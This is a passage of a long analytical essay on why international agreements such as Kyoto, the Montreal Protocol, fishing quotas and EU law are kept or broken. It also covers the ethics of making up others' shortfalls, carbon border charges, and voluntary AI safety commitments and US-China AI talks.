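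Members can also weaken a law before it becomes inconvenient. Climate Action Tracker's *EU slipping on action amid climate breakdown, aided by Germany* (2026) criticises a series of recent decisions of this kind and argues that Germany, which is likely to exceed its emission limits, was instrumental in them. For example, the EU let carmakers average their emissions over three years, a change that the Commission maintains leaves the climate targets intact. Gilliver (2026), in *EU powerhouses like Germany ‘on track’ to miss 2030 emissions goal*, explains that the EU's new target for 2040 is a 90 per cent cut from 1990 levels, but that foreign credits worth up to 5 per cent of 1990 emissions can count towards it from 2036. Changing EU rules at least requires a majority, whereas a country that fishes for mackerel can raise its quota alone.

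### Which powers made the difference

EU members are mostly rich democracies with close ties, so they might keep many of their promises even without a court. The EU's limit on budget deficits, normally 3 per cent of GDP, is a useful comparison because it applies to the same governments. The treaties don't let the Commission sue a country for an excessive deficit, and finance ministers have the final say on penalties. No government has ever paid a fine for its deficit. France and Germany exceeded the limit in the early 2000s, and in November 2003 the ministers put the procedures against them on hold.

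The ministers had little reason to punish each other, since any of them might be next. In the fisheries case, the Commission decided whether to sue, and France could neither veto that decision nor refuse the Court's jurisdiction. The Commission is still somewhat political, because governments nominate its members, and it may hesitate to sue nine countries over emissions, though it doesn't need their permission to do so.

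The EU can also collect a fine from a government that won't pay. In 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay 500,000 euros a day for continuing to mine coal at Turów, near the Czech border, despite an order to stop. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission withheld about 68.5 million euros from the EU funds Poland was due to receive. Poland still never closed the mine, and it settled the dispute with the Czech government in 2022.

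Withholding money works only while a country remains a member. Canada could leave Kyoto and lose little. A government that left the EU to avoid a fine would lose free access to its largest market, its citizens' right to live and work in other member states and, for poorer members, large subsidies. The United Kingdom left in 2020 for much broader reasons than fish or emissions. It now negotiates its mackerel quota as an independent coastal state, and the Commission can no longer deduct what it overfishes from its later quotas.

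## What a complying country owes when others fall short

The EU based its 2026 mackerel limits on scientific advice that its neighbours had exceeded, so it roughly did its own share without making up for their excess. Some philosophers would say it had done all that justice required, and others that a country in this position should do more. They have mostly argued about people rescuing drowning strangers, but several have applied their conclusions to climate change.

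### Strict and partial compliance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls divided the theory of justice into two parts. Strict compliance theory covers the principles that should govern a society whose members all follow them. Partial compliance theory covers how to deal with injustice, including topics such as punishment and civil disobedience. Rawls wrote mostly about the first. He accepted that the second covers the more urgent problems, but thought it needed the first as a basis. The principles for dividing shares belong to strict compliance theory, because they set out what each country should do assuming the others do their part.

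Suppose ten equal countries must together cut 100 units, so each has a fair share of 10. If four do nothing, the other six can either stop at 10 each, leaving 40 units uncut, or cut about 16.7 each to reach 100. The extra units will probably cost more than the first ones. If a country's total cost is half the square of its cut, 10 units cost it 50 and 16.7 units cost it 139, nearly three times as much.

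Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, explains why neither option is fully just. A fair division gives victims the protection they are entitled to and asks no country for more than its share. Once four countries default, the six can't provide that protection without doing more than their share.

### The case for stopping at 10

Liam Murphy and David Miller both hold that the duty of a complying country stops at its original share, but for different reasons. Murphy's argument, from *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), concerns beneficence, the duty to make other people's lives better:

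1. Beneficence is a project that everyone shares, and each person's duty is a part of it.
2. A principle for a shared project should not demand a greater sacrifice from someone because others refuse to do their part.
3. Nobody therefore has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone complied.

Murphy limits how much a country must sacrifice, not how many units it must cut, and within that limit it must still do as much good as it can. In the example, the four defectors have not made even their cheapest cuts. If they let others pay for these, the six complying countries could spend the same 50 each, spread the cuts evenly over all ten countries and achieve about 77 units instead of 60. Under Murphy's view, a country may therefore have to pay for more than 10 units of cuts, as long as they cost it no more than its own 10 would have.

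Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Bridging The Emissions Gap*, notes that Murphy admits the victims would be better off if compliers did more. His principle also has the awkward result that if two children are drowning and the only other bystander walks away, a person who has saved one child has no duty to save the second, even if it would be easy.

Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, asks what justice requires of agents who can prevent a harm together and can divide the work fairly. His answer is clearest in a later article, *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*:

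1. When several people could carry out a rescue, the duty falls first on the group.
2. A fair division turns it into a separate duty of justice for each member.
3. If a member refuses, that member has committed a wrong, but the duty does not pass to anyone else.
4. Each member's duty of justice therefore ends at the original share.

Miller compares this to two people who borrow a car and accidentally damage it. Each owes the owner half the repair bill, and if one refuses to pay, the other does not owe the whole amount. He applies the same reasoning to five rescuers and five victims. If four of the rescuers turn away, the fifth does not owe all five victims a rescue.

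Unlike Murphy, Miller thinks the fifth rescuer may have a humanitarian duty to save the other four victims if the burden is not excessive. Ignoring this duty would be a moral failing, but nobody could normally force the rescuer to carry it out legitimately, and the victims could not say that the rescuer had wronged them. According to Schwenkenbecher, Miller takes the same view of climate change. The six countries would have good reason to cut 16.7 units each, but nobody could legitimately make them do so.

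### The case for doing more

Garrett Cullity, Anja Karnein and Zofia Stemplowska all think that compliers can have a duty to make up a shortfall. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The victims have a claim to help because they need it badly and others can provide it at a reasonable cost.
2. The defectors' refusal leaves that need unmet.
3. The six can still meet it at a reasonable cost.
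4. They therefore have a duty to do so, even though the burden is unfair.

Cullity defends the first two steps. A person's reason to rescue a stranger is that the stranger is in danger and the rescue is easy, and both remain true when another rescuer has abandoned the stranger. It would be strange to help children orphaned by a flood but refuse to help children orphaned by a murderer because someone else caused their need.

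Karnein accepts Miller's claim that the original responsibility stays with the defectors, and agrees that it is unfair for compliers to do the defectors' work. But she separates what compliers owe the victims from how compliers and defectors should treat each other. The six compliers can therefore owe the victims 16.7 units and still have a complaint against the four defectors for the extra 6.7.

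Stemplowska makes the strongest claim but applies it to fewer cases. She limits the duty to do more to cases where people are in dire need, and doubts that a lecturer must mark the exams that a colleague has neglected. When the need is dire, solving the problem takes priority over dividing the burden fairly, and a country is excused only if doing more would require an unreasonable sacrifice. She also thinks that others may force a complying country to do more. Even a country that has not done its own share may do so on the victims' behalf if it will not help them itself, although it wrongs the complying country by using force.

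She argues against Murphy and Miller that a duty fixed in advance would be too rigid. If one bystander easily saved all ten drowning children, the other nine could hardly still have a duty to save one each, so duties must depend on what others do. This objection is weaker against Murphy than it seems, because his principle sets a maximum sacrifice and can require less when no one is left to help. He still has to explain why other people's actions can reduce a duty but never increase it.

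In practice, Miller is closer to this group than to Murphy. He and Stemplowska would both often tell the six countries to do more, but they disagree about whether anyone may compel them and whether victims could complain if they refused. Miller argues that if the rescuer owed all five victims the same duty, the four who were abandoned could demand compensation from the rescuer just as they could from the people who did nothing, which he finds repugnant. Karnein's distinction suggests an answer, since a country that cut 10 units might owe the victims something, but much less than the countries that cut nothing.

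### When a country may do less

A third view allows the six to cut less than 10 each:

1. A country has a duty to contribute because its contribution helps to protect someone.
2. If the others' defection makes the contribution useless, it protects nobody.
3. If the contribution would ruin the country without solving the problem, the cost is unreasonable.
4. In either case, the country may do less than its original share.

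Thomas Hobbes gave a version of the third premise in *Leviathan* (1651), writing that someone who keeps promises when nobody else does brings about their own ruin. Schwenkenbecher illustrates the second with an armoire that takes four people to lift, when only three are present. None of the three has a duty to lift a corner, but if the armoire is crushing somebody, they must look for another way to help.

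Schwenkenbecher also allows a country to withhold its contribution as a sanction, if this is likely to bring the others back to fair cooperation. Australia's climate pledge for 2020 shows why this excuse needs care. Australia promised a 5 per cent cut from 2000 levels unconditionally, up to 15 per cent if other countries made comparable commitments, and 25 per cent under an ambitious global deal. She argues the unconditional 5 per cent was far below Australia's fair share. Several other governments also made their larger cuts depend on what others did, so each could wait for the rest. Henry Shue, whom she quotes, points out that refusing to do more than one's share until others act is quite different from refusing to do even that share.

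### Emissions and a fish stock near collapse

For emissions, each unit cut does some good whatever the other countries do. For the fish, suppose each of the ten countries catches 20 units a year, and the stock will collapse unless the total catch falls by at least 100. The results are then very different:

| Cut by each of the six | Total cut | Emissions | Fish stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No harm avoided | Collapses |
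| 10 | 60 | Part of the harm avoided | Collapses |
| 16.7 | 100 | Target met | Survives |

The third view gives countries little excuse on emissions, because cutting 60 units is much better than cutting none. Its defenders may answer that other countries will cancel out the cuts. *Carbon Leakage and the Argument from No Difference* describes two ways this could happen. Lower demand for fossil fuels could reduce their price and encourage others to burn more, and deep cuts could make the problem seem less urgent. But a cut that is partly offset still helps. If other countries' extra emissions cancelled a quarter of every cut, a cut of 10 units would still reduce total emissions by 7.5. The six would have to cut about 22 units each to achieve the full reduction of 100, so leakage is a better argument against making up the whole shortfall than against doing one's share.

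In *Stepping in for the Polluters?*, Hohl and Roser (2011) defend a duty to make up for others' emissions. They argue that dangerous climate change violates human rights, which gives complying countries a reason to do more, though other considerations could outweigh it. They say critics lack the evidence to show that extra cuts are ineffective. Even if the critics were right, complying countries could help in other ways, such as paying for flood defences.

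Hohl and Roser accept that the extra burden is unfair but don't think this settles whether complying countries must take it on. Schwenkenbecher reports that they distinguish two complaints. The first is that a country that cuts more than its share falls behind the defectors. This complaint is too broad, because it also applies to a country that cuts only its share while others cut nothing. The better complaint is that complying countries must bear costs they would not have had if everyone had done their duty. Schwenkenbecher thinks the victims' claims can outweigh this complaint when the harm is both unjust and irreversible, and when the compliers would not suffer a greater unfairness than the victims.

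The fish example is harder for people who think a complying country owes only its original share. If the six cut 10 units each, they give up half their catch and the stock still collapses. Murphy could avoid this waste because he asks countries to do as much good as possible within their limit, so the six could instead use the same resources to help fishing communities prepare for the collapse. But to save the stock, each of the six would have to cut 16.7 units, which would leave them catching 3.3 each while each defector still caught 20.

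Stemplowska's argument requires the larger cut only if the collapse would put people in dire need, for example because they depend on the fish for food. It would not apply if the collapse only made some fleets less profitable. Even where the need is dire, the six have to act together, because if one country cuts 16.7 while the other five stay at 10, the total is only 66.7. Miller's idea that a group's first duty is to coordinate therefore applies to the larger cut as well as to the original shares. If one of the six dropped out, the other five would have to stop fishing completely. If only four were left, they could not save the stock, so the third view would excuse them from trying.

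This sharp boundary depends on countries knowing the threshold. If they knew only the range it fell in, like the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's poker-chip game, each extra unit within that range would again do some good, and a country could no longer be confident that its effort was useless.

Caney would also ask how well off the six countries are. He thinks a country with more than its fair share of resources should take the lead, while it may be unfair to ask anything of one with far less than its fair share. We can't expect the same of Bangladesh as of Germany. The example leaves out this difference because all ten countries in it are equal. Caney lists other responses too, such as accepting a less ambitious target, relaxing other moral ideals, or changing incentives so that fewer countries default.

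### Does making up the shortfall reward defectors?

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen objected that people will be more tempted to shirk if they know others must do their work for them. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, calls this his perverse incentives argument. In the ten-country example, if the others each cut only their own 10 units, a country that defects saves its own costs but loses the benefit of the 10 units it would have cut. If the others always bring the total back to 100, the defector saves the same costs without losing that benefit.

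Each defection also increases each remaining country's burden, from 16.7 units with six compliers to 20 with five and 25 with four. In *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory*, Chahboun compares the situation to the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. A government that convinces the others it will never cut can leave them to choose between making its share of the cuts and letting the harm happen.

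Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, replies that defectors remain responsible for their share even when others do it. They wrong the victims by failing to help and the compliers by leaving them extra work. Finley admits that this may not reduce the temptation to shirk. A government that doesn't mind being in the wrong could still find defection attractive.

Complying countries can also make up the shortfall now and demand compensation from the defectors later. Miller allows this even though he thinks justice does not require the extra work. In his example, a lifeguard refuses to interrupt his lunch, so a bystander carries out the rescue and can then demand compensation from the lifeguard. Karnein and Stemplowska likewise think defectors may owe compensation, and Schwenkenbecher wants countries to restore fairness in the long run.

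The amount defectors must repay affects their incentive to comply. With the costs assumed earlier, each of the four defectors saves 50, or 200 in total, while the other six countries spend about 533 on extra cuts. If the defectors repay only what they saved, they lose nothing by waiting, and the six still bear 333 of the extra cost. If they repay the full cost, about 133 each, they end up worse off than if they had complied. The six could instead pay the defectors to cut 10 units each at home, which would cost only 200, but a country that expected such an offer would have even less reason to act at its own expense.

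A defector may also deny that it caused any particular country's extra burden. Suppose each of the six complying countries can cut no more than 15 units, so together they reach 90. If one defector had cut its 10, the total would have reached 100, but the six would still have had to cut 15 each. The defector could therefore claim it owes them nothing, although it clearly failed the victims. Finley rejects this excuse using Alvin Goldman's account of voting, in which every vote for the winner contributes to the victory even if no single vote decides it. Each defector likewise contributes to the extra burden.

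A right to compensation does little for compliers if defectors can refuse to pay, as countries could avoid Kyoto's penalty by declining a new target. The case for making up a shortfall is therefore strongest when the harm is urgent and irreversible, because winning the dispute with defectors later would not undo it. The case is weaker for quotas that countries renegotiate every year, because defectors can expect the same help again and compliers may have time to press them before the damage becomes permanent.

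## What separates the agreements that were kept from those that were not

Complying countries only have to decide whether to make up a shortfall when others default, and some agreements have had far fewer defaults than others. The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Who sets the shares | How others check | What a defector loses | Can it leave? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Governments, by bargaining | Annual reports and expert review | Part of a future limit that it can refuse | Yes, at little cost | Every country that stayed complied, many with surplus allowances; the US and Canada were outside |
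| Paris Agreement | Each country for itself | Reports every two years and expert review | Reputation | Yes, at little cost | Nearly all joined; pledges are far too weak for the shared goal |
| Montreal Protocol | All parties, as a common schedule | Government data and independent air measurements | Trade in the chemicals, and funding | Yes, but it then faces the trade ban | Almost complete phase-out |
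| Mackerel | Each coastal state, or a group of them | Catch reports and scientific surveys | Little, apart from recent port bans on Russian vessels | No agreement on shares includes everyone | Catches about 39% above advice since 2010 |
| Bluefin tuna | ICCAT's members, usually by consensus | Observers, cameras and catch documents | Its main market, and future quota | Yes, but it would struggle to sell its fish | Ignored until 2007, largely kept since |
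| European Union | Members, by majority vote | The Commission and its inspectors | Fines, quota and EU funds | Only by leaving the whole EU | Emission limits met to 2020; nine countries behind for 2030 |

The principle used to divide the shares explains little about whether countries kept an agreement. Kyoto, Montreal and the tuna commission (ICCAT) all started from past use, with very different results. Good information isn't enough either. Countries know roughly how much mackerel each of them catches, but they have overfished it for years. Penalties without good information failed too, since ICCAT had a rule for repaying overcatch long before it could count the fish countries caught.

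The agreements that changed behaviour most let the other members take something valuable from a defector without its consent, and the defector could not get it back by leaving. Six cases can't prove that this was the cause. CFCs had substitutes, several years produced many young bluefin, and EU members have many other reasons to cooperate. Bluefin is the most useful comparison because largely the same countries first broke an agreement and then kept it, though their quotas and controls changed at about the same time.

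### Unable or unwilling

Two schools of thought disagree about why countries break agreements, and therefore about what to do about it. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally try to comply. They admit that nobody can prove this. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is hard to say how compliant that makes it. They still think the assumption is plausible, because officials follow established rules by habit, governments help write the treaties they join, and most leaders feel some obligation to keep them.

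On this view, deliberate cheating is rare, and most breaches have other causes:

- The wording is unclear. A 1972 treaty required the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars along the edge of its territory, without saying how far inland the edge extended.
- The government lacks the means. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their CFC consumption. Most of the others were developing countries without the necessary expertise.
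- Change takes time. A government may pass the right laws years before its power stations and factories emit less.

Threats do not solve any of these problems. Chayes and Chayes also regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value, so they prefer clearer rules, technical help and patient discussion. They compare treaties to speed limits in the United States, where police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit, and the system works as long as speeding stays within bounds.

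The Soviet radars show both the strength and the weakness of this approach. Some stood as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably allowed, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the border. After years of American complaints, it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty survived. But some observers thought the earlier American silence had encouraged the Soviet Union to go further.

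In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance was high and punishment rare, but denied that this showed punishment was unnecessary. Governments may have avoided treaties that would have needed it.

The temptation to cheat grows with the size of the cuts a treaty requires. Suppose each unit that a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, itself included, and cutting *q* units costs *q*²/2. A country acting alone would cut 1 unit. If a treaty requires *q* units, a country that goes back to 1 while the others keep cutting gains (*q* − 1)²/2. It gains nothing if the treaty requires 1 unit, 0.5 if it requires 2, and 8 if it requires 5. With ten countries, the best total for the group requires 10 units each, and cheating then gains 40.5. Countries will comply with a treaty that requires 1 unit even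 without penalties, but their compliance doesn't show whether they would comply with one that required 10.

### Testing both views on the six cases

Chayes and Chayes are right about Russia's late CFC phase-out and largely right about Ukraine's faulty emissions accounts. In both cases, help and discussion worked with governments that wanted to stay in good standing. Their three causes of noncompliance (ambiguous terms, limited capacity and the time needed for change) explain much less about Canada's exit from Kyoto. Canada had a clear number, a competent civil service and more than a decade between the negotiation and the end of the commitment period. The three causes explain the mackerel countries' conduct even less well, since those countries announce their excessive quotas in advance. Nor does a lack of technical assistance explain why French officials let undersized fish be sold for years.

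Chayes and Chayes write that if breaches are widespread, the original bargain probably failed to reflect the interests of those who have to live under it. That is plausible for mackerel, where Iceland and the Faroes rejected the old shares. But better bargaining cannot remove the conflict when the countries' claims add up to more fish than there are.

Downs and his colleagues explain Kyoto and Paris well. Russia could comply with Kyoto because its limit was far above its emissions, and under Paris each government decides how demanding its own target is. Montreal also fits their explanation, because it required deep cuts and had strong penalties. Japan's steady purchases of Kyoto units are a partial exception, since a sense of obligation or concern for its reputation must have influenced its decision.

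Bluefin is consistent with the theory, although it looks like another exception because the 2007 quota was about twice what scientists had advised and fleets still caught about twice the quota. A treaty's depth depends on what countries would otherwise do, and by that measure the quota was demanding for the fleets, even though it was too lenient to protect the fish. This also reveals a weakness in the theory, because nobody can observe what countries would otherwise have done. After any breach, a defender can say that the treaty was too deep for its penalties.

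The two views imply different first steps, but countries can use both, as the Montreal Protocol's parties do when they offer help before threatening to suspend trade. A government that keeps breaking the rules after it has received the money and expertise is probably unwilling rather than unable to comply. Offering help first delays any penalty, which does little harm if the breach is a late report but may do too much if a fish stock is near collapse.

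In *Enforcing International Law*, Victor (1999) criticised environmental negotiators for agreeing on commitments first and leaving enforcement until later. Kyoto's negotiators had done this. He argued that the apparent success of soft methods elsewhere was misleading and did not apply to global warming.

Domestic politics may help explain why governments keep signing treaties without penalties. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, suggest that such treaties can help politicians win elections. If the penalty is so strong that any party would comply, the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer one party over another. With a weaker penalty, a green party would comply and its opponent would not, so the treaty becomes an election issue. According to Newswise, the average voter prefers the less green party when the penalty is small and the green party when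 it is somewhat larger. The party in office can therefore negotiate whichever penalty helps it.

### What 224 studies found

The six cases are well known and may therefore be unusual. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to avoid this problem by collecting every study that had measured the effects of a treaty among more than two countries. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 such studies. Only 82 gave enough detail for their results to be combined statistically in a meta-analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

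Trade and finance treaties had consistent effects in the intended direction. On average, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. Studies even linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with increases in child labour, though this does not show that the convention caused them. One speculative explanation is that repressive governments gained diplomatic credit by signing and faced few consequences afterwards.

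Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed to make treaties more effective. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with the co-author Mathieu Poirier, an enforcement mechanism meant a specific sanction or consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority could deliver. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such benefit. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms, possibly because members could already retaliate against each other. Treaties from smaller negotiations also did better, as the theory of small coalitions would predict.

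The researchers had planned to compare policy fields and enforcement mechanisms before they began, as their protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, shows. This makes it less likely that they searched through many comparisons and reported the ones that looked interesting. The study still has important limits:

- Governments choose which treaties get penalties. If they add them mainly where they already intend to comply, the treaties with penalties will do better even if the penalties have no effect.
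- The finding on enforcement pools five very different fields, so it says little about environmental treaties in particular.
- To combine outcomes as different as child labour and trade, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If one treaty cut pollution by 2 per cent with a standard error of 0.5, its Z is 4. If another cut it by 20 per cent with a standard error of 20, its Z is 1. The measure shows how clearly a result differs from zero, which is not the same as how large it is.
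- A field can show no average effect and still include a success such as the Montreal Protocol.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms. Their evidence is a good reason to doubt that transparency alone will get countries to keep an agreement, but it is too weak to rule out every treaty without penalties, and they call for better studies.

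Researchers have found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. This may mean that negotiating and signing change policy more than the legal duties that follow. But governments may also sign when they are already changing their policies, which would produce the same pattern.

### What can replace a central enforcer

Reciprocity means that countries treat a defector as it has treated them. This is easy with tariffs, which a government can raise against a single country, but hard with emissions, because polluting more in retaliation also harms countries that kept their commitments. Harstad adds that investing heavily in clean energy makes a country less tempted to cheat, but also makes its threat to punish others by returning to fossil fuels less believable.

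Reciprocity works only if countries can find out who has cheated. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observes that treaties differ greatly in how they obtain this information. The Nonproliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, relies on an organisation that does its own inspections, while Kyoto and Paris rely mainly on governments' own reports.

Restricting market access was the strongest substitute for enforcement in the six cases, partly because Japan dominated the bluefin market and CFCs were easy to identify at customs. A buyer with many alternative suppliers has less reason to be strict, and so does a government whose own industry depends on the imports.

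Conditional funding suits countries that would comply if they could afford it. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) warns that such funding shifts the enforcement problem rather than solving it. Under the Montreal Protocol, the problem became getting rich countries to pay poor ones. This remains difficult, as the parties showed in 2026 when they decided to give the Multilateral Fund little more than half of its experts' lowest estimate.

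Reputation is the weakest of the four on its own. Barrett notes that a country known for breaking agreements may have trouble entering new ones. But global agreements need wide participation, so they can rarely turn a country away. Canada joined Paris after leaving Kyoto, and the United States rejoined Paris after its first exit. Reputation probably matters more in small groups that can choose their partners.

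Sometimes governments can avoid the need for international enforcement by changing who owns the resource. Iceland gradually extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles by 1975, and other countries eventually accepted the claim. It could then keep foreign boats away from its cod and enforce its own rules. Barrett points out that such zones turned most of the world's commercial fisheries into national ones. They help much less with mackerel, which swim from one zone to another, and they don't help with the atmosphere.

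### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed using market access to enforce climate policy. Members would set a carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the emissions from producing them. A uniform tariff is easier to administer than one based on each product's emissions, and it covers more of a non-member's exports.

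Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and modelled which would join a climate club at different carbon prices and tariffs. Without a tariff, no club was stable. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $50, the tariff had to be about 5 per cent or more, and at $100, even a 10 per cent tariff could not sustain a large club.

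A simplified example shows why the tariff has to rise so steeply. Suppose a country sells $200 billion of goods a year to club members, and joining at $25 a tonne would cost it $4 billion more than it gains. A 2 per cent tariff would also cost it $4 billion if its exporters bore the whole tariff. At $50 a tonne, the country would cut emissions by roughly twice as much, at twice the average cost per tonne, so joining would cost about $16 billion. The club would need an 8 per cent tariff to match that.

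Like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, the tariff becomes more effective as membership grows, so the club also needs enough members to reach a tipping point. Nordhaus also wanted governments to change trade law to permit the tariffs and prohibit retaliation. Countries that expect to pay the tariffs are unlikely to agree to this. The Climate Club that the G7 countries set up in 2022 has no tariff on outsiders.

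### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the closest large-scale measure in operation. It covers imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers had to start reporting emissions in October 2023, and they owe payment for imports since 1 January 2026. Nobody has paid yet, because certificates for 2026 imports only go on sale in February 2027. Importers must hand them in by the end of that September.

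The charge starts low because European producers still receive most of their emission allowances free, and importers get a matching deduction. Suppose the EU's benchmark for a type of steel is 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, and a certificate costs 75 euros. For 2026 the deduction is 97.5 per cent of the benchmark, or 1.365 tonnes:

| Emissions per tonne of steel | Charge for 2026 | Charge from 2034, with no deduction |
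|---|---|---|
| 1.4 tonnes (at the benchmark) | €3 | €105 |
| 2.0 tonnes | €48 | €150 |

The first year therefore shows little about how exporters will respond to the full charge. But it has given them a reason to measure their emissions, because importers without verified figures must use default values, which the EU has generally set high.

Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, the EU's charge is meant to stop production from moving to countries with weaker rules. The EU gives credit for a carbon price already paid abroad, so a government can keep the money by taxing its own exporters' emissions. Türkiye passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for a carbon market, and China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium. Both countries had other reasons to act, so it is unclear how much the EU's charge contributed. Nordhaus doubted that charges on the carbon in traded goods would persuade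 many countries to join a club, because those goods are a small part of most economies.

India, China and other developing countries call the EU's carbon charge on imports unfair. A steelmaker in India will face the same price per tonne of carbon as one in Germany, although Germany is far richer and has emitted much more per person. This conflicts with sharing the burden according to either ability to pay or past responsibility. The EU replies that it treats foreign and domestic producers alike, and that without the charge, some of the emissions it cuts at home would move abroad. Returning the revenue to poorer exporting countries would partly address the complaint, but the EU has not committed to this.

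Retaliation is a risk too. Russia began a dispute over the charge at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. That August, as part of a wider trade deal, the EU promised the United States that it would work on applying the rules more flexibly. If powerful countries can bargain for easier terms, the charge may fall hardest on those with the least influence.

### What targets can do without enforcement

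When each country wants to act as long as enough others do, a shared target can help just by making clear what to expect. If several large markets plan to end sales of petrol cars at around the same time, manufacturers have a reason to invest in electric ones, which makes the target cheaper for each government to meet.

A target also makes a shortfall visible. Anyone can add up the countries' mackerel quotas and see that they exceed the scientific advice. Without that advice, each country could describe its quota as reasonable. The shaming experiments suggest that exposing a shortfall can increase public support for complying.

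Campaigners can ask a court with power over their government to enforce an otherwise unenforced target. In 2019 the campaign group Urgenda won a case in the Dutch Supreme Court, which ordered the state to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court based the duty on human rights law and took the figure from the range of 25 to 40 per cent that scientists and UN climate conferences had long cited for developed countries as a group. The Netherlands narrowly met the target, with help from the pandemic. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden to the years after 2030, and the government raised its 2030 target from a 55 to a 65 per cent cut. Such lawsuits depend on independent courts and governments that obey them, so they do little about the countries most determined to ignore a target.

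### When targets mislead

A good compliance record is reassuring only if the targets, taken together, are strict enough to solve the problem. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, yet whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high.

Negotiations can also become a substitute for results. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*, by Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater, describes a pattern of many meetings and decisions with very little practical effect. A government can take credit for a new target immediately and leave its successors to answer for missing it. The risk is greatest when the deadline is decades away and there are no interim limits.

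A false promise can also do more damage than an open refusal if other countries rely on it. In the earlier fishing example, six countries could save the stock by cutting 16.7 units each, but if only five cut that much, they would achieve 83.3 of the 100 units needed. If the sixth refuses openly, the other five can cut 20 each instead. If it promises to cut and doesn't, they may not discover the shortfall until the season has ended.

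## AI commitments and proposed international AI bodies

No international agreement limits how much AI a country may develop. By December 2026, companies had made voluntary safety promises, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks, and several governments, companies and researchers had called for an international body. Most of the proposals would apply one standard or ceiling to everyone instead of giving each country its own target.

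### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a plan by February 2025 setting out which risks from its models it would consider intolerable, how it would test for them and what it would do about them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the limits set out in its plan. The companies chose these limits themselves, much as countries write their own NDCs under the Paris Agreement, and no outside body could penalise them for a breach.

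In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scores 16 companies against these commitments, using a detailed rubric and the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. The average score for this was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

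The scores measure how much evidence of compliance the public could see, so a company that scored zero may have protected its weights but kept its security measures secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites clearer failures, including cases in which leading companies fell short of promises to invest in safety.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of control:

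1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and tries to prevent them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

An outside auditor could be a real improvement on companies checking themselves. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so one company could face a much easier audit than another. The accord also creates no new law, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk its reputation. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

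### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the Chinese version uses "AI" where the American one uses "super intelligence". The agreement commits the two countries to talk but does not require them to limit AI development.

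Before Trump and Xi Jinping met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also planned to exchange their practices for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. The exchange could help each side understand the other's safety work, but it would not let either inspect the other's laboratories.

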